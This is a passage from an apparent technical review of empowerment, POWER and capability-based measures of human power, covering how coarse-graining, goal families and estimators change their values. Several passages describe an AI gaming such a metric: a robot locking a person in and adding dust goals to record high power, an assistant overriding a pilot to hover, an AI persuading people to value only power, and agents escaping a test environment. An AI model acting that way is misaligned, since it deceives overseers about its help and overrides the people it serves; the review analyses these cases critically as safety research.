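Taken literally, the rule hardly merges anything. Each speck of dust has a tiny gravitational effect on everything else, so two different patterns of dust never lead to exactly the same probabilities for D. It is safer to measure the capacity from the agent's actions to D itself. This cannot exceed the capacity to f(X), and an influence that is tiny compared with the noise adds almost nothing to it. The calculation must also assume that the agent knows only what it realistically could about the starting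 state. If the agent knew the exact states of all hundred other switches, it would have the full 1 bit, as in the doubling map.

The harder problem is choosing D. Suppose a forensic scientist across town will examine the dust next week and never ask about the door. If D is the scientist's report, the person locked in with the dust can have up to 3 bits of empowerment, and the person with the door and window has none. Measuring distance by the number of noisy steps between cause and effect would make the scientist close, since the dust may travel in a single sealed bag, and someone would still have to decide how many steps are far enough.

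Any such threshold also excludes things that matter only locally. Relief from a headache may leave no trace in the corridor an hour later, but the person in pain has good reason to want control over the headache.

A modeller might try to avoid choosing D by using the agent's own later options, merging two outcomes if they leave the agent able to do the same things in the long run. In the strategy game, this again gives a description in terms of resources. But the modeller still has to choose how to describe those later options. For example, a broom is a valuable resource if different patterns of dust count as different things to do, but a key is more valuable if only places count.

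## Letting goals decide which differences count

Whether the broom or the key is worth more depends on what people want to do. A modeller could therefore start from people's goals, and count two outcomes as different only if some relevant goal distinguishes them. If G is the family of relevant goals and g(x) measures how well outcome x meets goal g, the rule is

x and x′ share a cell whenever g(x) = g(x′) for every g in G.

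Suppose the family contains two goals, a shut door for quiet and an open window for fresh air. The person with the working door and window then has four cells to choose from and 2 bits of empowerment, while the locked-in person, who can arrange dust in eight patterns, has 0 bits. If somebody with an allergy wants the dust kept off the bed, the rule also distinguishes patterns that leave the bed clear from patterns that do not. The locked-in person then has 1 bit, instead of the 3 bits they would have if every pattern counted.

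The rule doesn't weigh goals by how much they matter. If even one person slightly prefers each pattern of dust to the next, all eight patterns count as different again, which restores all 3 bits. A measure that averages over goals could give such a preference little weight.

### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Each goal is a reward function R, which gives every state a number. The optimal value V*(s) is the largest total reward that an agent in state s can expect if it acts perfectly for R, where each step counts γ times as much as the one before. Their measure, POWER, averages this over a probability distribution of reward functions:

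POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

The subtraction removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent cannot change. The factor in front turns the remaining total into a weighted average of the reward per step.

Suppose an agent can move to any of k end states, where it then stays, and the reward of each one is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The agent picks the end state with the highest reward, so POWER is the expected maximum of k random numbers. All of them fall below x with probability xᵏ, which gives

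POWER = ∫ (1 − xᵏ) dx from 0 to 1 = k/(k + 1).

The result is exact if every end state is one step away. For longer routes it is a good approximation when γ is close to 1, so that delay matters little. One end state gives ½, two give ⅔ and ten give 10/11. Empowerment in the same cases is log₂ k, or 0, 1 and 3.32 bits, so the two measures rank them in the same order.

### Splitting a state into copies

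The two measures also respond alike when a modeller splits an end state into copies that the agent can choose among. For example, the modeller might replace the single end state "locked in" with ten, one for each pattern of dust that the agent can arrange. If chance picks the pattern instead, the two measures respond differently.

| Change to the description | Empowerment | POWER, independent rewards | POWER, same reward for all copies |
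|---|---|---|---|
| One end state becomes ten, and the agent chooses among them | 0 → 3.32 bits | ½ → 10/11 | ½ → ½ |
| Each of two end states becomes ten, and chance picks one of the ten | 1 → 1 bit | ⅔ → about 0.55 | ⅔ → ⅔ |

When the copy is picked at random, the agent chooses between two end states, each worth the average of its ten copies' random rewards. The average of many independent rewards is usually close to ½, so the better end state is only slightly better than the other. With a hundred copies of each end state, POWER is about 0.52, and it approaches ½ as the number of copies grows. Empowerment stays at 1 bit, as it did on the screen with random static.

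POWER changes in both cases because using independent rewards means assuming that people care about each pattern of dust as much as about anything else. The agent then seems to have many valuable options if it controls the dust, and most goals seem to depend on luck if it doesn't. Averaging over goals removes the effect of the copies only if each goal assigns them the same reward, as in the last column.

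The ranking of the two rooms therefore reverses when rewards ignore the dust, as it did for empowerment. With independent rewards for every microstate, the person locked in with eight patterns of dust has a POWER of 8/9, and the person with four settings of the door and window has 4/5. If rewards ignore the dust, the locked-in person's POWER drops to 1/2 and the other person's stays at 4/5.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER depends on the distribution. A distribution that rewards only one dead end gives that dead end the highest possible POWER. Their theorems therefore compare a distribution with all the versions of it that reassign the same rewards to different states. If one state has a copy of every useful option available from another, at least as many of these versions give the first state more POWER as give the second more.

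This removes the dependence on any single distribution, but the result still depends on the list of states. Suppose an agent must choose between the two rooms, and each outcome has an independent reward. If patterns of dust count as states, eight of the twelve outcomes are in the locked room, so the best outcome is there two thirds of the time and most goals favour being locked in. If states record only which room the agent is in and the positions of its door and window, there are five outcomes, and most goals favour the other room because it contains the best outcome four fifths of the time.

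### The dispute over the state graph

Turner and colleagues apply their theorems to the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends on one final screen. A player who survives can still reach thousands of other situations, so most reward functions favour staying alive. One could object that the final screen is really millions of states that look alike, in which case the same theorems would imply that most reward functions favour being caught.

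The defence is that nobody is free to redescribe the game this way, because a program's designers decide how it encodes its observations and actions. This encoding and the rules of the game together fix the state graph, the diagram of which states lead to which. The claim that the final screen is millions of states is therefore a claim about the software, and anyone can check that it is false. If the encoding did distinguish millions of final screens, and designers could reward each one separately, most such rewards would favour being caught.

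That answers the objection for a given program, but an encoding can itself contain pointless detail. Suppose an engineer adds a log of all past actions to the state, and the log affects nothing else. Different action sequences then always lead to different states. If the program always has the same number of actions, the state graph becomes a tree that branches equally everywhere, and with independent rewards POWER is the same in every state. The saturation argument therefore also applies to this goal-based measure.

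Suppose a sales chatbot's state is the full text of a conversation, including messages it writes after the customer has closed the window. Its POWER is the same before and after the customer leaves. This is arguably correct for goals about the text, because the chatbot can still write any text. But the owner wants sales, which are impossible once the customer has left. The right verdict depends on whether the goals concern text or sales, and we can't tell from the encoding alone which goals to use.

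In practice, designers seldom set a separate reward for every state. They reward features, such as dots eaten, touchdowns scored or ore stored in a chest. If f₁(s), f₂(s) and so on are the features of state s, a simple reward is

R(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + …

with a weight w for each feature. States with the same features get the same reward whatever the weights, so the list of features is itself a coarse-graining. If it leaves out the log, the log no longer affects POWER. Giving more probability to rewards with short descriptions has a similar but softer effect, because a reward that distinguishes between millions of logs usually takes a long time to write down.

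When a program has designers, features make it easier to examine the choice of which differences count, because anyone can look up which features the designers reward. No such list exists for people, so somebody has to supply a description of a person's possible goals before a robot can measure how much power that person has.

### Capability-based power

POWER assumes that the agent acts optimally for every reward function, which people do not. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, instead use a model of how a person would behave if they had each of many possible goals. A goal g is a set of states in which the person has what they want. The person's capability for g in state s is

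- C(s, g) = 1 if s is in g;
- C(s, g) = 0 if s is an end state outside g;
- C(s, g) = γ × the expected value of C(s′, g) in the next state s′ otherwise.

The expectation takes in chance, the person's own behaviour when pursuing g, and the behaviour of other people and the robot. Working backwards from the end states gives the probability that the person attains the goal, with a small reduction for each step of delay. The person's individual power, in bits, combines the capabilities for all the goals in the family:

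I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ, summed over the goals g.

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours reliable options. With ζ = 2, the value that Heitzig and Potham consider natural, four goals that a person can attain half the time each add up to 4 × (½)² = 1, the same as one goal they can attain for certain. If we ignore the discount for delay, a person who can attain any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits, the same as their empowerment over k outcomes.

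Capability-based power and empowerment usually differ when the world is noisy. Heitzig and Potham prove that, for a single choice with one goal per outcome, ζ = 1 and a perfectly rational person, individual power is at least as high as empowerment. For the worn button it is log₂(½ + 1) ≈ 0.58 bits, compared with an empowerment of 0.32. (With ζ = 2 it is log₂(¼ + 1) ≈ 0.32 bits, which happens to match.)

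The guarantee fails for people who make mistakes, and mistakes give a reason to prefer fewer options. Suppose a robot offers a person k actions, each with its own outcome. The person picks the intended action with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), where a higher β means fewer errors. Individual power is then highest when

k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the best menu has about 19 options and gives the person 2.40 bits. With 1,000 options, the person picks the right one only 2% of the time and gets −1.36 bits. Empowerment rises from 4.25 to 9.97 bits between these two menus, so a robot that maximised it would offer the longest possible menu. The person's unreliable choices are a second reason for a coarse description, and this reason applies even if they care about all 1,000 outcomes.

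Copies of a state cause the same problem for individual power as for POWER if each copy has its own goal. If the person can choose among ten copies of one end state, individual power rises from 0 to 3.32 bits. If chance picks among ten copies of each of two end states, there are twenty goals, and the person can attain each one with probability 1/10. With ζ = 2, individual power falls from 1 bit to log₂(20/100) ≈ −2.32 bits. If all copies of an end state share one goal, neither change affects individual power.

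Under one of Heitzig and Potham's axioms, if two situations do not affect each other and every goal combines a goal for one with a goal for the other, the person's total power must be the sum of their powers in each. In the room with six microstates, a family of goals that combines each door position with each dust position gives 1 + 1.58 = 2.58 bits, while a family with goals only for the door gives 1 bit. The result therefore depends on which goals the family includes, and the axioms leave that choice open.

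### Goal revelation

In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig connect individual power with empowerment through a third quantity. Goal revelation is the mutual information between the goal a person is pursuing and the path the world takes. It is high if someone who watches events unfold can tell what the person was after. The quantities form a chain:

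attainment floor ≤ goal revelation ≤ information conveyed by the person's actual actions ≤ empowerment.

Goal revelation cannot exceed the information the person's actions convey, because a goal can affect the world only through what the person does. That information cannot exceed empowerment, because empowerment is the maximum over a set of ways of acting that includes the person's actual behaviour. Empowerment here is the closed-loop version, measured over the whole path.

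The attainment floor comes from a guessing argument. Suppose there are N equally likely goals, and no path attains more than one. An observer guesses the goal by seeing which one the person attained. If people succeed with an average probability of at least c, the guess is right at least that often. Fano's inequality, a standard theorem that relates errors to uncertainty, then gives a minimum for goal revelation:

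floor = log₂ N − h(c) − (1 − c) log₂(N − 1),

where h(c) is the entropy of an event with probability c, and c is at least 1/N. For two goals and a 90% success rate, the floor is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If success is certain, it is log₂ N, so everything further along the chain must be at least that high.

The example of the robot with the board of seven switches shows that the chain does not work in reverse. In that example, the person has four possible goals and three steps.

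| What the robot enables | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of attaining each goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The switches | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| The goals | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 1 |

When only the switches work, the controls a person would use to pursue any of the goals do nothing, so the path is the same for every goal and carries no information about which one they have. Even if the person used the switches to signal their goal, they could convey at most 2 bits, because there are only four goals. Empowerment, by contrast, is T log₂(m + 1) bits over T steps for a board of m switches, and log₂(NT + 1) bits for real help with N goals. It is higher for the board whenever there are more switches than goals, and the margin has no upper limit.

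Drawing the cells according to the goals would correct this error, but neither empowerment nor goal revelation would detect crossed wires. Suppose a person pursues one of two goals, and an interface delivers it 90% of the time and otherwise fails in the same way for both. If the interface is then changed to deliver the other goal instead, goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can still work out the goal, but the chance of success falls from 90% to zero. After using the goals to decide which outcomes differ, a modeller must therefore use them again to check whether people get the outcome they were trying for.

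Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, the person had eight actions, which led to five outcomes with random probabilities. Each outcome was a possible goal. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation was 0.497 and the floor was 0.274. The same state had the highest empowerment and the highest goal revelation in 57.8% of the environments. The same state had the highest goal revelation and the highest floor in 41.8%.

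Two measures that picked states at random would agree only 2% of the time, so the agreement is substantial. The disagreements were also mostly between good states, since the state with the highest goal revelation had, on average, more empowerment than 98% of the others. But these environments favoured agreement because they had no switches that were irrelevant to every goal and no crossed wires. Even so, the rankings grew less similar as the researchers added goals and actions. According to the paper, a language model carried out its derivations and wrote its code. The chain rests on standard theorems, though, and the switchboard values are easy to check by counting.

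The simulations also show that different goals can lead to the same behaviour. In a third of the states, two goals called for the same action, so an observer could not have told from the action which of the two the person had. In general, if a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, watching the person reveals at most 1 bit about which goal they have.

### Choosing the goals

The main objection to all these measures is that the family of goals is itself a coarse-graining. Heitzig and Potham require only that every state belong to at least one goal. A single goal containing every state meets this requirement and gives everyone 0 bits. A separate goal for every microstate also meets it and restores the finest description. The requirement is as weak as lumpability, which also allows both extremes.

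An agent that benefits from a high score could exploit this freedom. Suppose a robot must keep a person's individual power high and can revise the list of goals. It could lock the person in a room, add a goal for each of 1,024 patterns they can make in the dust, and record 10 bits of power. Heitzig and Potham warn that the choice of goals and the level of detail in the robot's world model could both lead to "wishful thinking". The corresponding warning in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) concerned how the robot learns its model. Fixing the list before the robot acts and keeping it out of the robot's control would prevent this trick, but would not ensure that the goals were well chosen.

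Goals can also be too broad. For goals that overlap, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a second lower bound on the information that people's behaviour gives about their goals. It compares how often people attain the goal they pursue with how often they would meet a randomly chosen one. Suppose there are four goals and people attain the one they pursue 90% of the time. If each path meets one goal on average, chance would give 25%, and the bound is 1.37 bits. If the goals are so vague that each path meets three of them, chance would give 75%, and the bound falls to 0.10 bits, although the success rate is still 90%. A designer could therefore make a system look helpful by describing what people want in vague terms.

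The best reply to the objection is that many different goals may depend on the same differences. Someone who wants quiet, someone who wants to leave and someone who wants to keep a cat indoors all care about the door. Few people care about the exact pattern of the dust, even if some care whether there is dust on the bed. The same idea supported the rule based on what makes a difference far away, because that rule keeps whatever many distant goals depend on.

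But no description suits every possible goal. For any way of dividing outcomes into two cells, someone could earn a prize for correctly naming the cell. That division preserves exactly what this person needs, and any other division into two cells loses some of it. Agreement must therefore come from the goals people actually have or might plausibly have, which we can only learn from evidence. Heitzig and Potham suggest taking a list of generic human goals from large language models, which learn from a great deal of text about what people want. This list would probably include doors and leave out most dust, but it would also have the same gaps as the text.

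They also suggest weighting goals by how likely a person is to have them, and updating the weights as the robot learns more. If each of the eight dust goals has a weight of 0.01 and each of the four door-and-window goals has a weight of 1, the weighted sums are 0.08 for the locked room and 4 for the other. This ranks the rooms sensibly without removing the dust from the description. The eccentric's preferences count a little, rather than fully or not at all. However, the robot must form beliefs about what people want, which measures of this kind were meant to make unnecessary.

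### Maximising human empowerment

The choice of description matters in practice for a proposal in AI safety that an advanced AI system should maximise human empowerment instead of trying to learn human values. Its supporters argue that values are complicated and change over time, while health, knowledge and resources help with almost any long-term goal. The further ahead a person plans, the more the best plans for different goals start the same way, by keeping options open. An AI that gave people more options would therefore help them even if it didn't know what they wanted.

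Small experiments give this some support. Turner and colleagues cite studies in which agents that maximised a person's empowerment were helpful and an agent that minimised it behaved like an adversary. The experiments used simple worlds whose descriptions the researchers had chosen, so they do not show what would happen if a powerful system could look for unusual ways to raise the score.

One critic's example is a box that encrypts whatever a person types and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Suppose the person types 20 binary digits, and each of the roughly one million sequences leads to a different future. The person has 20 bits of empowerment but cannot tell which sequence leads where, so their chance of bringing about any particular future is about one in a million. With one goal per future and ζ = 2, their individual power is therefore −20 bits.

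A coarser description does not solve this problem. If the outcome is only whether the future is good or bad, the person still has 1 bit of empowerment, because some sequences lead to good futures and others to bad ones. But if a quarter of the futures are good, the person gets a good one a quarter of the time, whatever they intend. Capability-based power can account for the person's ignorance of the box if the model of their behaviour is accurate.

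Critics also point out that people often want to give up options. They spend money, go on submarine trips where they can do little but look out of the window, and chain themselves to trees in protest. An AI that maximised their empowerment might prevent all of these. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues mention an assistant, built by Du and colleagues in 2020, that used the variety of reachable final states instead of channel capacity. In a simulated moon landing, it helped human pilots at some settings. But when the researchers gave this variety too much weight, the assistant tended to override the pilot and hover, because landing would have reduced it.

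Supporters reply that the horizon was too short. A lander that hovers until it runs out of fuel will crash, so over a longer period landing keeps more options open. Similarly, a gate at the top of the stairs limits what a toddler can do in the next minute but protects far more of what they can do later. This is a fair reply to the moon-landing example, but a longer horizon makes the spending problem worse, because money saved leaves more options for later than money spent. Some supporters therefore accept that the AI would also need to learn people's values for short-term choices. Someone must then decide where the short term ends, which brings goals back into the calculation.

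A more serious worry is that empowerment does not depend on what people want. An AI could raise people's empowerment by persuading them to care only about gaining more power, and the score would not reflect the loss of their other aims. A measure based on a fixed set of possible goals has the same problem, because it measures whether people could achieve each goal if they pursued it, not whether they still want to.

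Helping one person can also harm others. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint by Yang and colleagues in which an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 27% to 56% of the generated environments. Heitzig and Potham address this by combining everyone's individual power into a single score that gives priority to people with little:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over people.

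The parameter ξ is positive, and higher values give the least powerful more protection. With ξ = 1, a pair of people with 1 bit each scores 0, while a pair with 2 bits and 0 bits scores −0.32. Heitzig and Potham have so far worked out the consequences only in small, stylised situations.

This priority makes the choice of goals more important, because a poor choice can send help to the wrong person. Suppose a robot can give one extra bit either to the person locked in with the dust or to the person with the working door and window. If every pattern of dust is a goal, the locked-in person has 3 bits and the other has 2, so the score rises more if the robot helps the other person. If the goals concern only the door and window, the locked-in person has 0 bits and the other still has 2, so the robot helps the locked-in person.

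## What description practical estimates assume

Every example so far gave the exact probabilities of its outcomes. Researchers who study robots or computer programs usually have to estimate these probabilities from a limited number of trials. The estimated empowerment can then depend on the description even when the true value does not.

### Counting outcomes in a limited number of trials

Suppose someone cuts the wires of a two-button panel, so that its 20-pixel screen shows only random static. A person at the panel has 0 bits of empowerment whether or not the description includes the static. A researcher who does not know about the wires presses each button 500 times and counts how often each pattern follows each button. With about a million possible patterns, hardly any comes up twice. Nearly every recorded pattern has therefore followed only one button and appears to identify it, so the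 mutual information calculated from the counts is almost 1 bit. If the researcher records only one pixel, the estimate is close to 0.

When the trials far outnumber the combinations of action and outcome, a standard formula gives the size of this error. If A actions have no effect on an outcome with S possible values, the information calculated from N trials is too high on average by about

(A − 1)(S − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits.

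The formula comes from a common statistical test of whether two variables are related. The test multiplies the estimated information by 2N ln 2, and for unrelated variables the result averages (A − 1)(S − 1). With A = 4 actions and N = 10,000 trials, the error is 0.022 bits for S = 101 outcomes and 0.0009 bits for S = 5.

Errors this small can still reverse a ranking. Suppose the four actions have no effect in one state, where the outcome has 101 possible values, and convey 0.01 bits in another, where the outcome has five. After 10,000 trials in each state, the estimates average about 0.022 bits for the first and 0.011 bits for the second, so the state where the agent has no control nearly always ranks higher.

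Coarse-graining can therefore make an estimate more accurate, a benefit that does not appear in the exact theory. Merging the 101 outcomes into five cells removes almost all the false influence, but it may also remove real influence. With 10,000 trials, merging makes the average estimate more accurate only if it loses less than about 0.02 bits of real influence. With 100,000 trials, the limit is about 0.002 bits, so more data justify a finer description.

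A researcher can also reduce the error without merging anything, by shuffling the recorded actions among trials from the same starting state. Shuffling breaks any real connection between action and outcome, so the information that remains is due to chance. The researcher can then subtract the average of this remainder over many shuffles from the original estimate, although the correction is only approximate when the actions have an effect. Maximising over mixtures of actions makes the error worse, because the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm gives more weight to actions whose outcomes stand out, and in a small sample some stand out by chance.

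### Inferring the action from the outcome

Counting doesn't work for camera images or web pages, because they almost never repeat exactly. Many researchers instead train a decoder, a program that takes the starting state and the outcome and gives a probability for each thing the agent might have done. If the decoder can identify what the agent did, the agent's choice must have affected the outcome.

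Let A be the agent's choice, which may be an action, a sequence or a policy. The mutual information is the average of log₂ [p(a | y, s) / p(a | s)], where p(a | y, s) is the true probability of a choice given the outcome. Replacing this unknown probability with the decoder's probability q gives the Barber–Agakov bound:

I(A; Y | s) ≥ average of log₂ [ q(a | y, s) / p(a | s) ].

The left side exceeds the right by the average of log₂ (p/q), where p stands for p(a | y, s). This average is never negative. For any outcome, the average of log₂ (q/p) is at most the logarithm of the average of q/p, because the logarithm curves downwards. The average of q/p is Σ p · (q/p), which is at most 1 because the decoder's probabilities add up to 1, so the average of log₂ (q/p) is at most 0. The bound is therefore exact if the decoder gives the true probabilities, and too low otherwise.

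For example, an agent with two working buttons has 1 bit of empowerment. If the decoder always gives the correct button a probability of 90%, the bound is log₂ (0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.85 bits. If someone then cuts the wires and the decoder still gives one button or the other a probability of 90%, it is right only half the time, and the bound falls to −0.74 bits. Mutual information cannot be negative, so a negative bound means the decoder is poor. The estimate can also be too high if researchers test the decoder on its training records, because it may have memorised chance patterns.

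Ji and colleagues report in *Scaling Empowered Agents* that Mohamed and Rezende applied this method to empowerment in 2015, using a decoder that infers the agent's action sequence from the outcome. It was one of the first uses of deep learning to maximise empowerment, and they demonstrated it in simple worlds.

A decoder can also coarse-grain the outcome without the researchers intending it. If it receives only a summary f(y), such as the numbers a neural network produces from an image, two outcomes with the same summary share a cell, even if the researchers believe they are using the full image. The bound then cannot exceed I(A; f(Y) | s), however well they train the rest of the decoder.

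Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, describe a small test world where an agent can choose between two states that offer the same future possibilities. When they forced the decoder to treat the two states alike instead of letting it distinguish them, the agent's empowerment fell from 0.69 to 0. Since 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2, the constraint apparently removed a full bit. A designer could impose such a constraint by accident by using one network to summarise both starting states and outcomes, because two states with the same future may be interchangeable as starting points but not as outcomes.

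### What a learned description leaves out

A decoder needs only the differences that help it identify the agent's behaviour. Bastankhah and colleagues divide the state of the world into three parts. The first responds to the agent's actions, like the agent's position in a maze. The second does not respond but affects what the actions can do, like a gate that opens and closes on a timer. The third does neither, like a flickering colour on the walls. If the third part changes independently of the others, at least one of the best ways for the agent to behave does not depend on it. If the agent and decoder also use no more information than they need, the learned description leaves it out.

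The researchers tested this in a maze, with a simulated four-legged robot, and in a simulated kitchen seen through camera images. They added random numbers or pixels that the agent could not affect. The learned descriptions were at least roughly a thousand times as sensitive to the relevant parts of the state as to the noise. Programs that later learned tasks in these environments did better with the learned descriptions than with the raw, noisy states.

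This is good evidence that a decoder can drop static by itself, but the dust in the locked room differs from static because the person can arrange it. Training a decoder to recognise what the person did therefore favours keeping information about the dust. The theorem also does not cover the faulty screen with the corner light, because a single random event determines both the light and whether the picture is inverted.

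A learned description can also leave out things that matter later. Bastankhah and colleagues describe an agent that ends up in the same place beside a door, which is open or locked by chance. Both outcomes give the same evidence about what the agent did, so the description of outcomes merges them, although the agent has far more control afterwards if the door is open. The description of starting states keeps them apart, but it merges states that differ only in which button does what, so it would not show that someone had swapped the controls.

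### Skills in place of action sequences

Over long horizons, there are too many action sequences for a decoder to learn them all. Newer methods let the agent choose a skill instead. A skill is a policy, labelled z, that picks each action based on the current state and z. The decoder tries to recover z from the outcome. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues show that all labels can be used equally often without lowering the maximum, because a behaviour that needs more weight can have several labels.

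Such a method measures the skills the program has learned, so it can miss control that the agent could have. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues train two policies together. One learns skills that lead to distinguishable outcomes. The other uses the resulting estimate of empowerment as its reward, so it moves to states from which those skills work well.

They also restrict which variables the decoder sees, while the policies see everything. They warn that an agent could otherwise score highly by changing things that it can control but that don't matter. A simulated four-legged robot in an arena with a ball shows the effect of this restriction. When the decoder saw all 42 variables, including the angles of the robot's joints, the robot went to the middle of the arena, and its skills took it in different directions from there. When the decoder saw only the ball's position, the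 robot went to the ball, and its skills kicked the ball in different directions.

In Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, the outcome was the player's inventory. The researchers left out health, hunger and thirst because the program could have gained empowerment by learning to lower its own health. The program reached seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements without being rewarded for them, while the best earlier method for reward-free exploration reached about 5.5. This success is partly due to the choice of outcome, because collecting materials and making tools directly change the inventory. Avoiding zombies helps indirectly, because a dead player can no longer change the inventory.

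The design of the decoder also affected the results. With the robot's 42 variables, a decoder that took full account of the starting state learned to recognise tiny movements, which raised the estimate without producing useful behaviour. The researchers got better results from a decoder that detected only a consistent direction of change in the learned description. Replacing it with a more flexible one made training less stable and behaviour worse. A limited decoder can act as a useful coarse-graining because it ignores small differences that the estimate was not meant to count, even though the Barber–Agakov bound implies that a more flexible decoder should allow a better estimate.

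*The Geometry of Empowerment* gives a partial guarantee that empowerment estimated from skills is useful. Suppose the world has a finite list of states, and each state's reward is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance equal to the number of states. If the agent can choose its best skill after learning the rewards, its expected reward is at least about half of the information its skills convey, measured with natural logarithms. If all the rewards are scaled down, the guaranteed amount shrinks in proportion. The guarantee fails if only some states matter, because an agent can then have very high empowerment over the rest and gain almost nothing. It therefore assumes, as POWER with independent rewards does, that every state on the list matters equally.

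### Grouping an agent's models by what they achieve

The agent itself may also have to choose a description. Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) measure an agent's control over its own future models of the world in *What Is Worth Representing?* The agent now chooses a series of edits U to its model, such as adding or removing a rule, and the outcome is the resulting model Z. They call the capacity of the channel from U to Z representational empowerment.

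Two models can differ in wording and still support the same plans, so the researchers group models by a list Γ(Z) of the goals that the agent achieves when it plans with each one. Because the list depends only on the model and the environment, the data-processing inequality gives

max I(U; Γ(Z) | z) ≤ max I(U; Z | z),

where z is the current model. The grouped value is thus a lower bound on the full one. If n edits lead to n different models that all achieve the same goals, the full value is log₂ n bits and the grouped value is 0.

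The researchers tested the idea with a game about flasks whose properties affect one another. At each step, players chose to see the effects of their actions on a scale with two, four or eight levels. The finer scales gave noisier readings. The 70 human players chose the middle scale 43% of the time, the finest 38% and the coarsest 19%. Players who used the middle scale more tended to achieve more goals, though the correlation was weak (0.24).

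In simulations, the researchers varied which scale was the most reliable. Using ordinary empowerment, the program always favoured the finest scale, because the score grew with the number of levels. Using representational empowerment, it chose the middle scale on 63% of decisions when that scale was the most reliable, and the finest on 97% when the finest was the most reliable. When the coarsest scale was the most reliable, the choice depended on the amount of data. With 1,000 trials per task, the program could average out the noise and still chose the finest scale 91% of the time, but with 20 trials it chose the coarsest 59% of the time. Counting involves the same trade-off between detail and data.

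The choice of scale also affected learning. Simulated agents that used representational empowerment to choose the scale, and ordinary empowerment to choose what to try, scored 0.70 out of 1 for recovering the causal rules in new tasks. Choosing the scale at random reduced this score to 0.38, and choosing what to try at random reduced it to 0.51. Grouping by goals still requires the right goals. In another experiment, a language model proposed the goals for a grid world but never included placing one object next to another. Every method tested failed more than 85% of the time on a new task that required this.

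### Agents that read and write text

Text makes the choice of description harder to see. "The agent is at (1, 2)" and "located at x = 1, y = 2" describe the same state, but a program that counts strings treats them as different outcomes. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) proposes EELMA, a method for language model agents that act by writing text.

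EELMA works from recordings of what an agent read and did:

1. A pretrained network turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers in which texts with similar meanings tend to be close together. A further network reduces the list to 32 numbers.
2. The program learns to pick the text that actually came later from a batch that also contains texts from other recordings. It does this once from the current text alone and once from the current text and the agent's action.
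3. The estimate is the average difference between the two scores for the true later text, which shows how much knowing the action helps.

Under ideal training, the difference between EELMA's two learned scores approaches the logarithm of p(later text | current text, action) / p(later text | current text), whose average is the mutual information. The action is a single step, and the later text comes from a random time. EELMA estimates effective empowerment because it does not maximise over actions, so an agent that could do many things but always does the same one scores zero. Because the estimate is a difference between learned scores, it can be too high, too low or negative.

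The researchers tested EELMA in two settings where they could calculate the right answers: a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between rods. When another language model reworded the descriptions, a method based on counts had typical errors of 0.30 bits in the grid world and 0.44 bits in the puzzle, while EELMA's errors were 0.05 and 0.13 bits. EELMA had successfully grouped different wordings of the same description, at least in these simple worlds.

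They then compared the estimates with performance on WebArena, a test in which agents carry out tasks on copies of real websites. They measured performance by discounted reward, which is higher for quicker successes. Across four models, the rank correlation between the estimates and this reward was between 0.83 and 0.94 on three of the four sites. The fourth, a shopping site where agents also had to reason about prices, showed no clear relationship. With all the sites pooled, the correlation was only 0.39, though still higher than for simpler measures such as the variety of pages visited.

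Estimated empowerment matches success less closely when successes are counted without the discount. OpenAI's o3 completed more of its tasks than GPT-4o on three of the four sites, but its estimated empowerment was lower on all four. The evidence therefore supports a link between empowerment and quick success more than a link with success in general. It also comes from a few models that newer ones have since replaced.

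Two failures show that the text descriptions counted stray web pages and error messages as outcomes, even when the models were failing their tasks. On the copy of the discussion site Reddit, one model left the test environment in 41% of its attempts, often for the real Reddit, and the variety of outside pages raised its score. In a customer-service test with a success rate of only 3% to 7%, smaller models made up invalid commands and received varied error messages. Each invalid command left a trace, as the sealed agent's movements did, and the text description included it, so EELMA gave the smaller models higher scores than the more capable model.

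In another experiment, an agent had to find a username and password before it could use a site's administration pages. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, compared with −0.09 bits for invalid ones. The negative score is an estimation error, but the difference was statistically significant. This suggests that the method could flag moments when an agent gains access to new resources.

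Which differences an embedding discards depends on the pretrained network, the reduction to 32 numbers and the recordings used for training, so nobody chooses them directly. Training favors keeping differences that help match actions with later texts, so the embedding may drop one that is rare in the recordings, such as an extra zero in a payment. The tests with reworded text show that EELMA can ignore harmless differences, but they don't show that it keeps all the important ones. The WebArena agents also saw at most 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) of each page, so anything beyond that limit was already missing when the text was embedded.

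### What a reported value must state

Three of the estimates in this literature, all under the name of empowerment, differ in almost every choice that determines the number:

| What to state | Pendulum of Jung and colleagues | Crafter player of Ji and colleagues | Web agents of Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Angle and speed, with added noise | Inventory | Embedded text |
| What the agent chooses | One of 125 action sequences | A learned skill | A single action |
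| How it chooses | Best mixture | Best skills the program has learned | Its own habits |
| When someone reads the outcome | After three steps | At a random time | At a random time |

A value of 0.5 bits in one column can't be compared with 0.5 bits in another. To make values comparable, a report also has to give the starting state or the range of states averaged over, what the agent knows about that state, and the unit. The 0.69 in the experiment of Bastankhah and colleagues would be about 1 bit if the unit is nats, but only 0.69 bits if the unit is bits.

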